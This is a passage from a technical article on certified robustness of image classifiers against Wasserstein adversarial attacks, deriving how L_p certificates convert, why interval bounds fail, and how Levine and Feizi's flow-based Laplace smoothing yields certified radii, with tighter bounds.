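We can calculate typical values of $M$ from the average pixel values of common datasets. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), a paper on a different kind of attack, lists these averages. The MNIST average is 0.1307, and multiplying by 784 pixels gives a total mass of 102.5. The CIFAR-10 averages for the three colour channels are 0.4914, 0.4822 and 0.4465, which add up to 1.4201, and multiplying by 1,024 positions gives 1,454. For ImageNet, at the usual input size of 224 by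 224, the same calculation gives about 67,600.

| Certificate | Average total mass | Intensity that may move one pixel | Wasserstein radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ 0.1 on MNIST | 102.5 | 0.1 | 0.00098 |
| $L_\infty$ 2/255 on CIFAR-10 | 1,454 | 0.0078 | 0.0000054 |
| $L_2$ 0.5 on ImageNet | 67,600 | 0.35 | 0.0000052 |

The last two columns are calculations from the rule and the average masses, not published results. The first two certificates came with the networks Wong and colleagues attacked, and the third is the radius that Cohen and colleagues certified for 49% of ImageNet pictures. For a particular picture, the rule uses that picture's mass instead of the average, so a thin "1" with half the average mass gets twice the radius.

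The third column gives the allowance in units of one fully white pixel, or one full colour value for colour pictures. The MNIST certificate covers changes of up to 0.1 in all 784 pixels at once, but against a Wasserstein attacker it guarantees only that the label stays the same if a tenth of one white pixel's intensity moves one step. On CIFAR-10, the allowance for the whole picture is 2/255 of one full colour value, moved one step.

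The attacks start far outside these radii. On MNIST, the search by Wong and colleagues began at 0.3, about 300 times the covered radius. On CIFAR-10 it began at 0.001, 185 times the covered radius, and the headline radius of 0.1 is about 18,500 times the covered radius. So the certificate accounts for almost none of the 61% accuracy that the certified CIFAR-10 network kept at 0.1.

#### Can the rule be improved?

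The conversions from $L_p$ certificates to Wasserstein radii cannot be improved by much. An attacker whose Wasserstein radius $\rho$ slightly exceeds $r/M$ can move slightly more than $r$ from one pixel to a neighbour, which leaves the $L_\infty$ ball of radius $r$. Every edge of a pen stroke has pairs of pixels that allow this, one with enough intensity to spare and the other with room for it. The same move shows that the $L_2$ and $L_1$ conversions are the best possible, except for large $L_2$ certificates. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, no pixel can change by more than 1, so the squared $L_2$ change is at most $2M\rho$. An $L_2$ certificate of radius $r$ therefore covers a Wasserstein radius of $r^2/(2M)$, which beats the general rule once $r$ exceeds 1.41. For an $L_2$ radius of 3.0, the intensity that can safely move by one pixel rises from 2.1 to 4.5 full colour values,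 but on ImageNet that is still a Wasserstein radius of only 0.00007.

The $L_\infty$ certificate also covers many images outside the Wasserstein ball. Suppose someone dims a whole MNIST digit by 10% and spreads the removed light over 103 dark pixels about ten pixels away. The Wasserstein distance is about 1.0, but no pixel changes by more than 0.1, so the certificate still guarantees the label. For other alterations, it guarantees nothing beyond a distance of 0.001.

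The Wasserstein distance lies between half the $L_1$ change and half the $L_1$ change multiplied by the longest distance between two pixels. Lellmann and colleagues prove the upper limit. The longest distance on a 28 by 28 grid is 54 steps, so two alterations with equal $L_1$ changes can have Wasserstein distances that differ by a factor of 54. Converting an $L_1$ guarantee into a Wasserstein guarantee has to assume the smallest of these distances, which occurs when all the intensity that moves goes to adjacent pixels.

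Higher resolution makes this worse. Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples its total mass and halves the width of a pixel relative to the picture. As a result, the Wasserstein radius that a given $L_\infty$ certificate covers, measured in picture widths, falls by a factor of eight.

The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on how colour is normalised. Levine and Feizi divide a colour image by the sum over all three channels, and the table does the same. Hu and colleagues normalise each channel separately and add the three distances. The largest channel has a mass of about 503, so in their units the 2/255 certificate covers a radius of about 0.000016. The guarantee has hardly changed, because the same movement of light also counts about three times as much in those units.

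#### Everyday changes

The conversion is a worst case, and ordinary changes to a picture spread their effect over many pixels. Hu and colleagues measured some on MNIST, in both distances:

| Change to the digit | $L_2$ change | 1-Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 5% of the width | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Shift by 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Shift by 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Rotation by 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Rotation by 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 |
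| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 3.2 | 0.3 |

At a Wasserstein distance of 1.0, the general bound allows an $L_2$ change of 145, and the version that respects the pixel range allows 14.3. The smallest shift produces a change of only 5.2, but even that is too large for an $L_2$ certificate from smoothing at the usual noise levels. With noise of $\sigma=1$ and 100,000 unanimous votes, the method of Cohen and colleagues can't certify a radius above about 3.8.

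The table also shows how the two measures grow. A shift four times as long has about four times the Wasserstein distance but only twice the $L_2$ change, because thin strokes soon clear their old positions. (The corresponding $L_2$ figures for CIFAR-10 run up to 82.6, which is impossible for values between 0 and 1, so Hu and colleagues presumably measured them on rescaled pixels.)

### Interval bounds

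Besides converting a finished certificate, a developer could reuse earlier work by keeping the verification method and replacing the $L_p$ ball with the Wasserstein ball. Wong and colleagues tried to work out how to do this, and much of the method carried over. The certificates they trained in 2018 rely on a dual problem, and adapting it to a new set of alterations only requires maximising a linear function of the image over that set. For a Wasserstein ball, a simplified version of their projected Sinkhorn iteration does this, with the column multipliers held fixed instead of updated.

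The difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear units. A ReLU, the most common kind, passes a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. To bound what a ReLU can output, the verifier needs an interval that contains every input the attacker could cause. If the interval is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit behaves like a linear function and the bound is exact. If the interval includes zero, the verifier has to allow for both cases, and the bound gets looser as the interval gets wider. Most verifiers of the time computed these intervals by starting with one per pixel and passing them forward layer by layer.

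The starting intervals are useless for a Wasserstein ball. A small Wasserstein perturbation can move all of a pixel's intensity to its neighbours, or fill the pixel from them, so each pixel taken separately can reach its minimum or maximum. Wong and colleagues call the resulting bounds vacuous and the problem a fundamental obstacle.

By the conversion rule, a pixel can gain or lose up to $M\rho$ at a Wasserstein radius of $\rho$, so the smallest box of intervals is essentially the $L_\infty$ ball of radius $M\rho$. On MNIST, a white pixel holds 1/102.5 of the intensity, so a radius of about 0.01 is enough to move all of it to a dark neighbour. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.0007 is enough to move a full colour value. Dark pixels far from any light are somewhat safer, because filling one from $k$ pixels away requires $k$ times the radius. But at a radius of 0.1, an attacker can fill any MNIST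 pixel within about ten pixels of a white one, which includes most of the picture.

Each pixel's interval is correct, but the box formed by combining them is loose because it allows every pixel to reach its extreme at the same time, while an attacker with a radius of 0.01 can do this to only one. If all 784 intervals run from 0 to 1, the box contains every possible image, including clean examples of all ten digits. Only a classifier that gives every image the same answer can be certified on that box.

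A first-layer unit shows how much the box adds. The MNIST network of Wong and colleagues begins with filters that compute weighted sums over patches of 4 by 4 pixels. If one filter adds up the 16 values, and the patch is black with a white pixel just outside it, an attacker with a radius of 0.01 can move that pixel's light into the patch and raise the sum from 0 to 1. Intervals from 0 to 1 for each pixel would allow any sum up to 16. For a unit that adds up the whole picture, the sum stays the same because moving light doesn't create any, but the intervals would allow any sum from 0 to 784.

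Attacks that don't involve transport can cause the same problem. Wong and colleagues note that $L_0$ attacks, which limit the number of changed pixels, and $L_1$ attacks, which limit the sum of all changes, don't convert naturally to intervals either. An $L_1$ budget of 1 also lets an attacker change any one pixel from black to white. The problem arises whenever pixels share a budget that is large enough for one of them but far too small for all. Calling it "fundamental" is therefore an overstatement, because verification is still possible without intervals on pixels. Wegel, Assion and colleagues later avoided the problem in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) by verifying flows between pixels instead.

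### Is the threat really non-additive?

Levine and Feizi class the Wasserstein ball as a non-additive threat model, but any alteration of an image $x$ can be written as adding a perturbation $\Delta$, and Wong and colleagues define their ball as a set of images $x+\Delta$. In a stricter sense, "non-additive" would mean that the size of an alteration depends on $x$ as well as on $\Delta$. The 1-Wasserstein distance between images of equal mass depends only on $\Delta$, so it isn't non-additive in that sense either.

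The reason is a theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein, which gives the distance in a second form:

$$W(x,y)=\max_f\Big\{\sum_i f_i\,(x_i-y_i)\;:\;|f_i-f_j|\le C_{ij}\ \text{for all } i,j\Big\}.$$

One can read $f_i$ as the value of a unit of light at pixel $i$. The values at two pixels may differ by at most the cost of transport between them, so rearranging the light can't change its total value by more than the total transport cost. The theorem states that the best choice of values reaches the minimum transport cost exactly. The formula depends only on the difference $x-y$, as Lellmann and colleagues and *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) both note. It defines a norm on these differences, because doubling the difference doubles the distance, the triangle inequality holds, and only a zero difference gives a distance of zero.

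This norm is usually called the Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm, but Lellmann and colleagues call it the dual Lipschitz norm and use "Kantorovich–Rubinstein" for a version that also limits the size of $f$. Without that limit, the formula gives infinity for any difference that doesn't sum to zero, because adding a constant to $f$ can raise the value indefinitely. With the limit, the penalty for creating or removing light is finite, and the norm becomes the ordinary $L_1$ norm when the penalty for moving light is large enough.

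Removing light that two pictures have in common does not change the distance between them, because a transport plan can leave that light where it is. *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) describes this property as invariance under mass subtraction. If a plan moves some light from pixel 1 to pixel 2 and an equal amount from pixel 2 to pixel 3, moving that amount directly from pixel 1 to pixel 3 covers no more distance.

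This argument fails for squared distances. In a row of ten pixels, suppose half of the intensity is on pixel 1, and the target picture has that amount on pixel 3 instead. If the other half is on pixel 10 and stays there, the squared cost is $0.5\times2^2=2$. If the other half is on pixel 2, each half can move one pixel, at a squared cost of $0.5+0.5=1$. The squared cost differs even though the difference between the original and target pictures is the same in both cases. With plain distances, the cost is 1 in both cases. So the 2-Wasserstein threat is non-additive in the strict sense, while the 1-Wasserstein threat that the attack and the certificate mainly use is additive, with an unusual norm. The 1-Wasserstein ball has the same shape around every picture, except that no pixel may become negative.

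Unlike $L_p$ norms, the Wasserstein distance links neighbouring pixels, because it depends on how far light moves between them. Hu and colleagues say that $L_p$ attackers perturb each pixel independently, but strictly this is true only of $L_\infty$, since $L_1$ and $L_2$ attackers must share one budget among the pixels. Still, no $L_p$ norm depends on where the changes are. Take a row of 28 pixels in which half of the values rise by a small amount $a$ and half fall by $a$. If rises and falls alternate, each bit of light moves one pixel and the Wasserstein distance is $14a$. If all the rises are on the left and all the falls on the right, each bit moves 14 pixels and the distance is $196a$. The two changes are the same size in every $L_p$ norm.

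The dual formula for the Wasserstein distance $W$ also gives a second proof of the $L_1$ inequality. The $L_1$ norm of $x-y$ is the largest value of $\sum_i f_i(x_i-y_i)$ when every $f_i$ lies between $-1$ and 1. Any two such $f_i$ differ by at most 2, and distinct pixels are at least one unit apart, so the halved values $f_i/2$ differ by no more than the distance between their pixels, as the dual formula requires. The $L_1$ change is therefore at most $2W$.

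The formula matters in practice for a unit that computes a weighted sum of the pixels. An $L_\infty$ attacker can change the sum by up to the radius times the sum of the absolute weights. A Wasserstein attacker who counts distance in grid steps can change it by at most $M\rho$ times the largest difference between the weights of two adjacent pixels. A Wasserstein attacker may therefore be able to change the sum less when the weights are large but vary smoothly across the picture than when they are small but change sharply from one pixel to the next. A filter trained to resist one kind of attacker may be badly suited to resisting the other.

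The same mismatch affects randomized smoothing. Independent noise on each pixel ignores which pixels are neighbours, and its guarantee extends to the Wasserstein ball only through the $L_1$ inequality. Levine and Feizi used this approach as their baseline: they added Laplace noise to every pixel of the normalised image, applied an existing $L_1$ certificate and halved the radius. In theory the baseline is worse than their own method by a factor of only $\sqrt2$, but the gap was larger in their MNIST experiments. Independent noise also changes the total brightness of a region, which the classifier may need, whereas moving light between two pixels inside the region leaves that total unchanged. For a square of $k$ by $k$ pixels, the variance of the total is $k^2\sigma^2$ with independent noise and $4k\sigma^2$ when the noise moves light between neighbours, because only exchanges across the border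 change the total.

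## Wasserstein smoothing: how the guarantee is derived

Levine and Feizi represent an image by the intensity that passes between adjacent pixels rather than by pixel values. In these coordinates the Wasserstein distance becomes an $L_1$ distance, so an existing certificate against $L_1$ attacks applies directly, without the factor of 2 lost in converting from pixel noise. Most of the derivation is about the change of coordinates.

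### A row of pixels

Take a row of $n$ pixels with total intensity 1, and let $\delta_i$ be the net intensity that passes from pixel $i$ to pixel $i+1$. A negative $\delta_i$ means that intensity passes to the left. Each pixel gains what arrives from its left neighbour and loses what it sends to its right neighbour, so the new row $x'$ is

$$x'_i = x_i + \delta_{i-1} - \delta_i, \qquad \delta_0=\delta_n=0 .$$

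If we add up these equations from the left end, all the flows cancel except the last one, which leaves

$$\delta_i = \sum_{j\le i} x_j - \sum_{j\le i} x'_j .$$

The flow across each border is the difference between the two running sums at that point. Two rows therefore determine the flows between them completely. Here is an example with four pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
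| Original row $x$ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Altered row $x'$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Running sum of $x$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Running sum of $x'$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Flow to the right, $\delta_i$ | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

A mass of 0.2 moves from pixel 1 to pixel 2. Another 0.2 moves from pixel 4 to pixel 3, where half of it stays and the other 0.1 continues to pixel 2. The absolute values of the flows add up to 0.5, which is the Wasserstein distance between the rows. No transport plan can have a smaller total, because the first $i$ pixels together must lose $\delta_i$. Every plan must therefore move at least $|\delta_i|$ across the border between pixels $i$ and $i+1$.

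To turn flows into coordinates, Levine and Feizi compute the flows to every row from one fixed reference row, for example the row with all its intensity on pixel 1. The flows from $(1,0,0,0)$ to $x$ are $(0.6, 0.5, 0.4)$, and the flows to $x'$ are $(0.8, 0.4, 0.2)$. Subtracting the first triple from the second gives $(0.2,-0.1,-0.2)$ again. So every row of four pixels corresponds to three numbers, and the $L_1$ distance between two triples equals the Wasserstein distance between the rows.

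### Flows on a grid

For an image with $n$ rows and $m$ columns (so $n$ no longer counts all the pixels), a local flow plan $\delta$ lists the net flow between every pair of adjacent pixels. It has one entry for each of the $(n-1)m$ vertical pairs and $n(m-1)$ horizontal pairs, about $2nm$ in total. An MNIST digit has 1,512 such pairs. The flow domain is the space of all these plans.

The function $\Delta$ applies a plan to a picture:

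$$\Delta(x,\delta)_{i,j} = x_{i,j} + \delta^{\text{vert}}_{i-1,j} - \delta^{\text{vert}}_{i,j} + \delta^{\text{horiz}}_{i,j-1} - \delta^{\text{horiz}}_{i,j} ,$$

with zero for any flow that would cross the edge of the picture. Every entry of $\delta$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total intensity stays at 1. Individual pixels can become negative, and the function $\Delta$ allows this.

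Plans also add up. Applying one plan and then another has the same effect as applying their sum:

$$\Delta(\Delta(x,\delta),\delta') = \Delta(x,\delta+\delta') .$$

If an attacker alters a picture by one plan and the defender then adds a random plan, the result is the same as if the defender had started from the clean picture and drawn the random plan from a shifted distribution. The proof depends on this equivalence.

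Unlike in a single row of pixels, the plan between two pictures is not unique. Moving an amount $a$ in a circle through the four pixels of a 2 by 2 block leaves the picture unchanged but adds flow to the plan. An MNIST image contains 729 such blocks, and each gives an independent way to change a plan without changing its effect. Even the plan with the least total flow need not be unique, since intensity that moves to a diagonal neighbour can go across and then down, or down and then across.

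Levine and Feizi therefore need the following lemma. For any two normalised images, with the $L_1$ ground distance,

$$W(x,x') = \min_{\delta\,:\;x'=\Delta(x,\delta)} \|\delta\|_1 .$$

Any plan that turns $x$ into $x'$ gives an upper bound on the distance, and the best plan gives the distance itself.

### Why steps between neighbours are enough

The lemma depends on a linear program that Ling and Okada developed to compare image descriptors quickly, in *An Efficient Earth Mover's Distance Algorithm for Robust Histogram Comparison* (2007). They proved that flows between neighbours are enough to compute the earth mover's distance if the ground distance is the number of grid steps. For an MNIST digit, this reduces the number of unknowns from 614,656 to about 3,000, one for each direction between each pair of neighbouring pixels.

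The proof shows that the two formulations have the same minimum. For example, if an ordinary transport plan moves some intensity two columns to the right and one row down, the ground distance is 3. Moving the same intensity between neighbouring pixels takes three steps that cost 1 each, so the total is also 3. Replacing every long move in this way, and dropping the intensity that stays where it is, gives a plan between neighbours with the same total cost.

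The other direction starts with flows between neighbouring pixels. If a pixel both receives and sends intensity, we can send the smaller of the two amounts directly from the original sender to the final receiver. By the triangle inequality, the direct route is no longer than the route through the middle pixel, so the cost can't rise. Each such merger removes at least one flow. Repeating this leaves no pixel that both receives and sends. The remaining flows, together with the intensity that stays in place, form an ordinary transport plan that costs no more than the original flows.

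Levine and Feizi halve the number of unknowns once more by replacing the two opposite flows between a pair of neighbours with their difference, the signed entry $\delta$. The size of a difference never exceeds the sum of the two flows, so this can't raise the cost either. (They write the program with the sign of the flows reversed compared with Ling and Okada, which makes no difference because the Wasserstein distance is symmetric.)

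The lemma fails for the $L_2$ ground distance because a straight diagonal move is shorter than the two grid steps that would replace it. Radii for the $L_2$ distance therefore need the division by $\sqrt2$ described earlier.

### Adding noise to the flows

Ordinary randomized smoothing adds noise to the pixels. Wasserstein smoothing draws a random flow plan and applies it to the picture. Every entry of the plan is an independent draw from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a density proportional to $e^{-|z|/b}$ on both sides. Its standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt2\,b$. The smoothed classifier has the scores

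$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[f(\Delta(x,\epsilon))\big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the random plan and $f$ is the base classifier. If $f$ gives a score of 1 to the label it chooses and 0 to the others, $\bar f_i(x)$ is the probability that $f$ answers $i$ on a noisy copy.

In the row of four pixels, a random plan of $(0.03,-0.01,0.02)$ would turn $(0.4,0.1,0.1,0.4)$ into $(0.37,0.14,0.07,0.42)$. Each flow adds to one pixel exactly what it takes from its neighbour. A pixel away from the edges of a picture is part of four flows, so its noise has variance $4\sigma^2$, four times what it would be if the defender added the same noise directly to each pixel. Flow noise has an advantage only in sums over regions. By the variances given earlier, it disturbs the total of a square less than pixel noise does once the square is more than four pixels wide.

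At $\sigma=0.01$, one of the levels Levine and Feizi used on MNIST, the noise on an interior pixel has a standard deviation of 0.02. That is about twice the value of a white pixel in an average digit, which holds about 0.01 of the image's total intensity. A single noisy pixel is therefore almost useless as evidence, and the base classifier has to recognise the digit from larger areas.

### What Laplace noise guarantees

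The reason for choosing Laplace noise is that shifting it changes its density by a limited factor. Suppose an attacker shifts the centre of the noise by a plan $d$. The density $q$ at any point $z$ then changes by the factor

$$\frac{q(z-d)}{q(z)} = \exp\!\Big(\frac1b\sum_k \big(|z_k|-|z_k-d_k|\big)\Big) \le e^{\|d\|_1/b} = e^{\sqrt2\,\|d\|_1/\sigma} ,$$

because $|z_k|$ and $|z_k-d_k|$ differ by at most $|d_k|$. The same limit applies to the probability of any event, including the event that the network answers "cat". If $\|d\|_1\le\rho$, the attack can multiply or divide the probability of each label by at most $E=e^{\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}$. With $\sigma=0.01$ and $\rho=0.005$, for example, $E$ is about 2.03, so no label can become much more than twice as likely.

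Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, turned this limit into a defence. Differential privacy is a framework for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one record. It requires that a small change to the database multiply or divide the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor. Some versions also allow a small additive constant, which is zero for Laplace noise. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the picture as the database and its pixels as the records. The attack can at most divide the top label's score by $E$ and multiply a rival's by $E$, so the top label stays ahead if its original score is more than $E^2$ times every rival's.

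The guarantee doesn't depend on the network, because no computation on the noisy data can undo the limit. Researchers call this the post-processing property. It also covers the step that turns a noisy flow plan into a noisy picture, because that step is a computation on noisy data too.

In Levine and Feizi's theorem, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, although they write the noise as $\text{Laplace}(0,\sigma)$, where the second parameter is usually the scale $b$. Lecuyer and colleagues also define the noise by its standard deviation, but they omit the $\sqrt2$ from their formula for the largest certifiable attack. That formula is correct if $\sigma$ is the scale. An implementation that used the standard deviation instead would make every radius 41% too large.

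### The theorem and its proof

Levine and Feizi's theorem applies this result to flows. Let $i$ be the label with the highest smoothed score on $x$. If

$$\bar f_i(x) \;\ge\; e^{2\sqrt2\,\rho/\sigma}\,\max_{i'\ne i}\bar f_{i'}(x) ,$$

no attack of Wasserstein size up to $\rho$, measured with the $L_1$ ground distance, can push another label ahead of $i$. On every attacked picture $\tilde x$ in that ball, $i$ still has the highest smoothed score or at worst ties for it.

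The proof has to get around the fact that a picture no longer has unique flow coordinates. It goes as follows:

1. Fix a reference image $u$, an even grey in which all pixels hold the same intensity. By the lemma, at least one plan turns $u$ into $x$. Choose any such plan and call it $\delta_x$.
2. Define a classifier on plans instead of pictures, $f^{\text{flow}}(\delta)=f(\Delta(u,\delta))$. It applies the plan to the grey image and runs the network on the result.
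3. Let $\delta^*$ be the cheapest plan from $x$ to the attacked picture $\tilde x$. By the lemma, $\|\delta^*\|_1=W(x,\tilde x)\le\rho$.
4. Because plans add up, $\delta_x+\delta^*$ turns $u$ into $\tilde x$. So in the flow domain the attack is a shift whose $L_1$ size is at most $\rho$.
5. For the same reason, adding noise to the plan $\delta_x$ produces the same noisy pictures as applying the noise directly to $x$. The smoothed scores of $f^{\text{flow}}$ at $\delta_x$ are therefore $\bar f(x)$, and at $\delta_x+\delta^*$ they are $\bar f(\tilde x)$.
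6. Apply the result of Lecuyer and colleagues to $f^{\text{flow}}$.

The choice of $\delta_x$ in the first step doesn't matter, since all plans from $u$ to $x$ lead to the same noisy images. The argument would also work with another reference in place of the grey image, such as $x$ itself, for which $\delta_x$ is zero.

The defender never has to find an optimal transport plan or compute a Wasserstein distance. For each noisy copy of an MNIST digit, the program draws 1,512 random numbers, one for each pair of adjacent pixels. It adds each number to one pixel in the pair, subtracts it from the other, and runs the network once. This takes hardly more computation than adding noise directly to the pixels, while the attacker still has to compute the computationally demanding projections of Wong and colleagues.

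### The radius in practice

Checking the theorem's condition directly would require an upper bound on the score of every rival label. Levine and Feizi avoid this by using only $p$, a lower bound on the probability of the top label. All the other labels together have a probability of at most $1-p$, so no single rival can have more. The condition becomes $p \ge e^{2\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}(1-p)$, and solving for $\rho$ gives

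$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt2}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

This is the radius for the $L_1$ ground distance. Dividing it by $\sqrt2$ gives a safe radius for the $L_2$ ground distance that Wong and colleagues use:

$$\rho_2 = \frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

The radius is positive only if $p$ exceeds one half, the same test as for Gaussian noise.

Suppose $\sigma=0.01$ and the votes show that the top label's probability is at least 0.99. Then $\ln(0.99/0.01)$ is 4.60, so $\rho$ is 0.0162 and $\rho_2$ is 0.0115. For an MNIST digit of average mass, an attacker can move the intensity of 1.2 white pixels by one step without changing the label. The $L_\infty$ certificate of 0.1 guaranteed this only for a tenth of a white pixel.

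To find $p$, Levine and Feizi use the voting procedure of Cohen and colleagues, with 1,000 noisy copies to choose the candidate label and 10,000 to bound its probability at 95% confidence. The largest radius this procedure can certify is $\rho_2 = 2.03\sigma$, when all 10,000 votes agree and $p$ is 0.9997. Each tenfold increase in the number of votes raises this maximum by $0.58\sigma$.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) reports that Wasserstein smoothing had only limited success on time series, both in the share it certified and in accuracy under attack, though it helped somewhat against small attacks. The number of noisy copies may partly explain this. The experiments used $\sigma=0.01$ and averaged over 100 copies. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, $p$ is only guaranteed to be at least 0.97 at 95% confidence, and the formula for a row then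 gives a radius of at most about 0.012. The redundancy of plans on a grid can't explain the weak result, because a time series is a row of numbers and its flow coordinates are therefore unique.

### Colour pictures

A colour image has three channels of pixel values: red, green and blue. Wong and colleagues' attack moves intensity only within a channel, so Levine and Feizi give each channel its own flow plan and independent noise, with the same $\sigma$ for all three. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels per channel, or 5,952 in total.

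The lemma still holds if the three channels together sum to 1. With no transport between channels, the minimisation splits into three separate problems, and

$$W(x,\tilde x) = \sum_{K\in\{R,G,B\}} s_K\,W\!\Big(\frac{x^K}{s_K},\frac{\tilde x^K}{s_K}\Big),$$

where $s_K$ is the share of the intensity in channel $K$. Scaling a channel by $s_K$ scales its flows by the same factor, so each term equals the smallest $L_1$ norm of a plan for the unscaled channel. The sum is the smallest $L_1$ norm of the three plans joined into one long list. From there the proof is the same as for grey pictures, and the radius formula doesn't change. In particular, there is no penalty for having three channels.

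The red channel holds 34.6% of the intensity in an average CIFAR-10 image, so shifting only that channel by one pixel produces an image at a Wasserstein distance of 0.346 from the original, provided no intensity is lost at the edge.

The certificate applies only if the attack preserves the total intensity of each colour channel, not just of the whole image. Making one pixel slightly greener without taking that green from other pixels is outside the threat model, however small the change, because no transport plan connects the two images. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about the result.

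### A larger radius from the same votes

The radius formula is correct, but it gives a smaller radius than the guarantee allows. Suppose the top label has a probability of 0.9. Levine and Feizi's condition holds up to $E=3$, where it assumes that the top label could fall to $0.9/3=0.3$ while a rival rises to $0.1\times3=0.3$. These changes can't happen together because the probabilities must add up to 1. If the top label fell to 0.3, the other labels would total 0.7, seven times their original total. With $E=3$ they can total at most 0.3, so the top label must keep at least 0.7.

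It is enough to apply the limit once, to all the other labels together. They start with at most $1-p$, and the top label keeps its majority as long as $(1-p)E<\tfrac12$. In the example this allows an $E$ of up to 5 instead of 3. Solving for the radius gives

$$\rho < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}, \qquad\text{and for the } L_2 \text{ ground distance}\qquad \rho_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)} .$$

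Teng, Lee and Yuan derived this $L_1$ bound for Laplace noise in 2019. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved it again with a general method that tracks the probability $q$ of the wrong labels as the attack grows. Under Laplace noise, a small extra shift of size $t$ can raise $q$ by at most $qt/b$. So $q$ grows at most exponentially with the size of the attack, and the radius is the attack size at which $q$, growing at this maximum rate, would rise from $1-p$ to one half.

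The new bound can replace the old one in the last step of Levine and Feizi's proof, since that step works with any $L_1$ certificate for Laplace noise. The difference between the two $L_2$ radii is

$$\frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)} ,$$

which is positive for every $p$ above one half because $4p(1-p)$ is then less than 1. For a top label that barely wins, the gain is negligible. As $p$ approaches 1, the ratio of the two radii approaches 2.

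| Lower bound $p$ | Radius from Levine and Feizi's formula | Radius from the tighter bound | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $0.10\sigma$ | $0.11\sigma$ | 10% |
| 0.9 | $0.55\sigma$ | $0.80\sigma$ | 46% |
| 0.99 | $1.15\sigma$ | $1.96\sigma$ | 70% |
| 0.999 | $1.73\sigma$ | $3.11\sigma$ | 80% |
| 0.9997 | $2.03\sigma$ | $3.71\sigma$ | 83% |

These radii are for the $L_2$ ground distance and are calculated from the two formulas, not taken from published results. Even 10,000 unanimous votes, shown in the last row, do not give the full factor of 2. The improvement needs no extra training or sampling, because it uses the same noise, network and votes.

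#### Is this the best possible radius?

For $L_1$ attacks in general, the certified radius can't be improved if the defender knows only $p$. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) works through the case of an attacker who shifts a single coordinate. The worst base classifier uses only that coordinate and gives the top label whenever the noisy value is below a threshold. Its probability of answering correctly falls to one half exactly when the shift reaches $b\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$. The limit on the density ratio proves the certificate for attacks in other directions, which, as the paper points out, this calculation alone doesn't do.

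The worst-case classifier can exist for a single row of pixels, where the image determines each flow, but not for a grid, where flow plans that differ by a loop produce identical images and a network receives only the image. The bound therefore covers classifiers that no network could implement, and analysing the noisy images directly might certify a somewhat larger radius.

A defender who also bounds the runner-up's probability can certify a larger radius. If the top label has probability at least $p_A$ and no rival has more than $p_B$, *TSS* (2020), a paper on certifying image transformations, gives a radius of $b\ln\frac{1}{1-p_A+p_B}$ for noise on one coordinate. The density ratio extends this result to any number of coordinates, since the top label keeps at least $1-(1-p_A)E$ and a rival reaches at most $p_BE$. When $p_B=1-p_A$, the radius reduces to the earlier, tighter bound.

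Levine and Feizi's original theorem, which compares the two scores directly, can give a larger radius when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. For $p_A=0.6$ and $p_B=0.05$, it certifies an $L_2$ radius of $0.62\sigma$, compared with $0.40\sigma$ from the formula with $1-p_A+p_B$ and $0.11\sigma$ from the tighter bound that uses $p$ alone. A careful implementation would compute all the bounds and keep the largest, using enough votes to bound both $p_A$ and $p_B$ at the stated confidence.

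#### Other noise and other bounds

Yang and colleagues got better results against $L_1$ attacks with uniform noise than with Laplace noise. Uniform noise draws each coordinate evenly from the interval between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. On CIFAR-10, they certified 59% of images at an $L_1$ radius of 1.0 on the pixels, compared with 39% for Laplace noise. On ImageNet, the figures were 49% and 40%.

Uniform noise fills a cube, and shifting the cube by $d$ moves at most a fraction $\|d\|_1/(2\lambda)$ of it outside its old position. The attack can therefore add at most that amount to the probability of the wrong labels, so the $L_1$ radius is $2\lambda(p-\tfrac12)$. The flow lemma doesn't depend on the type of noise, so the same formula would hold for uniform noise on the flows. At equal standard deviations, it would give a larger radius than the tighter Laplace bound for $p$ below about 0.94,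 and a smaller one above that. At $p=0.9$, $\rho_2$ would be $0.98\sigma$ with uniform noise and $0.80\sigma$ with Laplace noise. With uniform noise, $\rho_2$ could never exceed $1.22\sigma$, even if the votes were unanimous.

Another improvement probably doesn't carry over to flows. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) certifies larger $L_1$ radii by using the fact that an attacker has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. That restriction matters for pixels because the noise is often about as wide as the permitted range, but flows have much more room relative to the noise. Even in a row of pixels, where the flow coordinates do stay between 0 and 1, that range is a hundred times the noise level of 0.01, so ruling out plans outside it would exclude almost nothing that a small attack could reach.

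## What Wasserstein smoothing certified on MNIST and CIFAR-10

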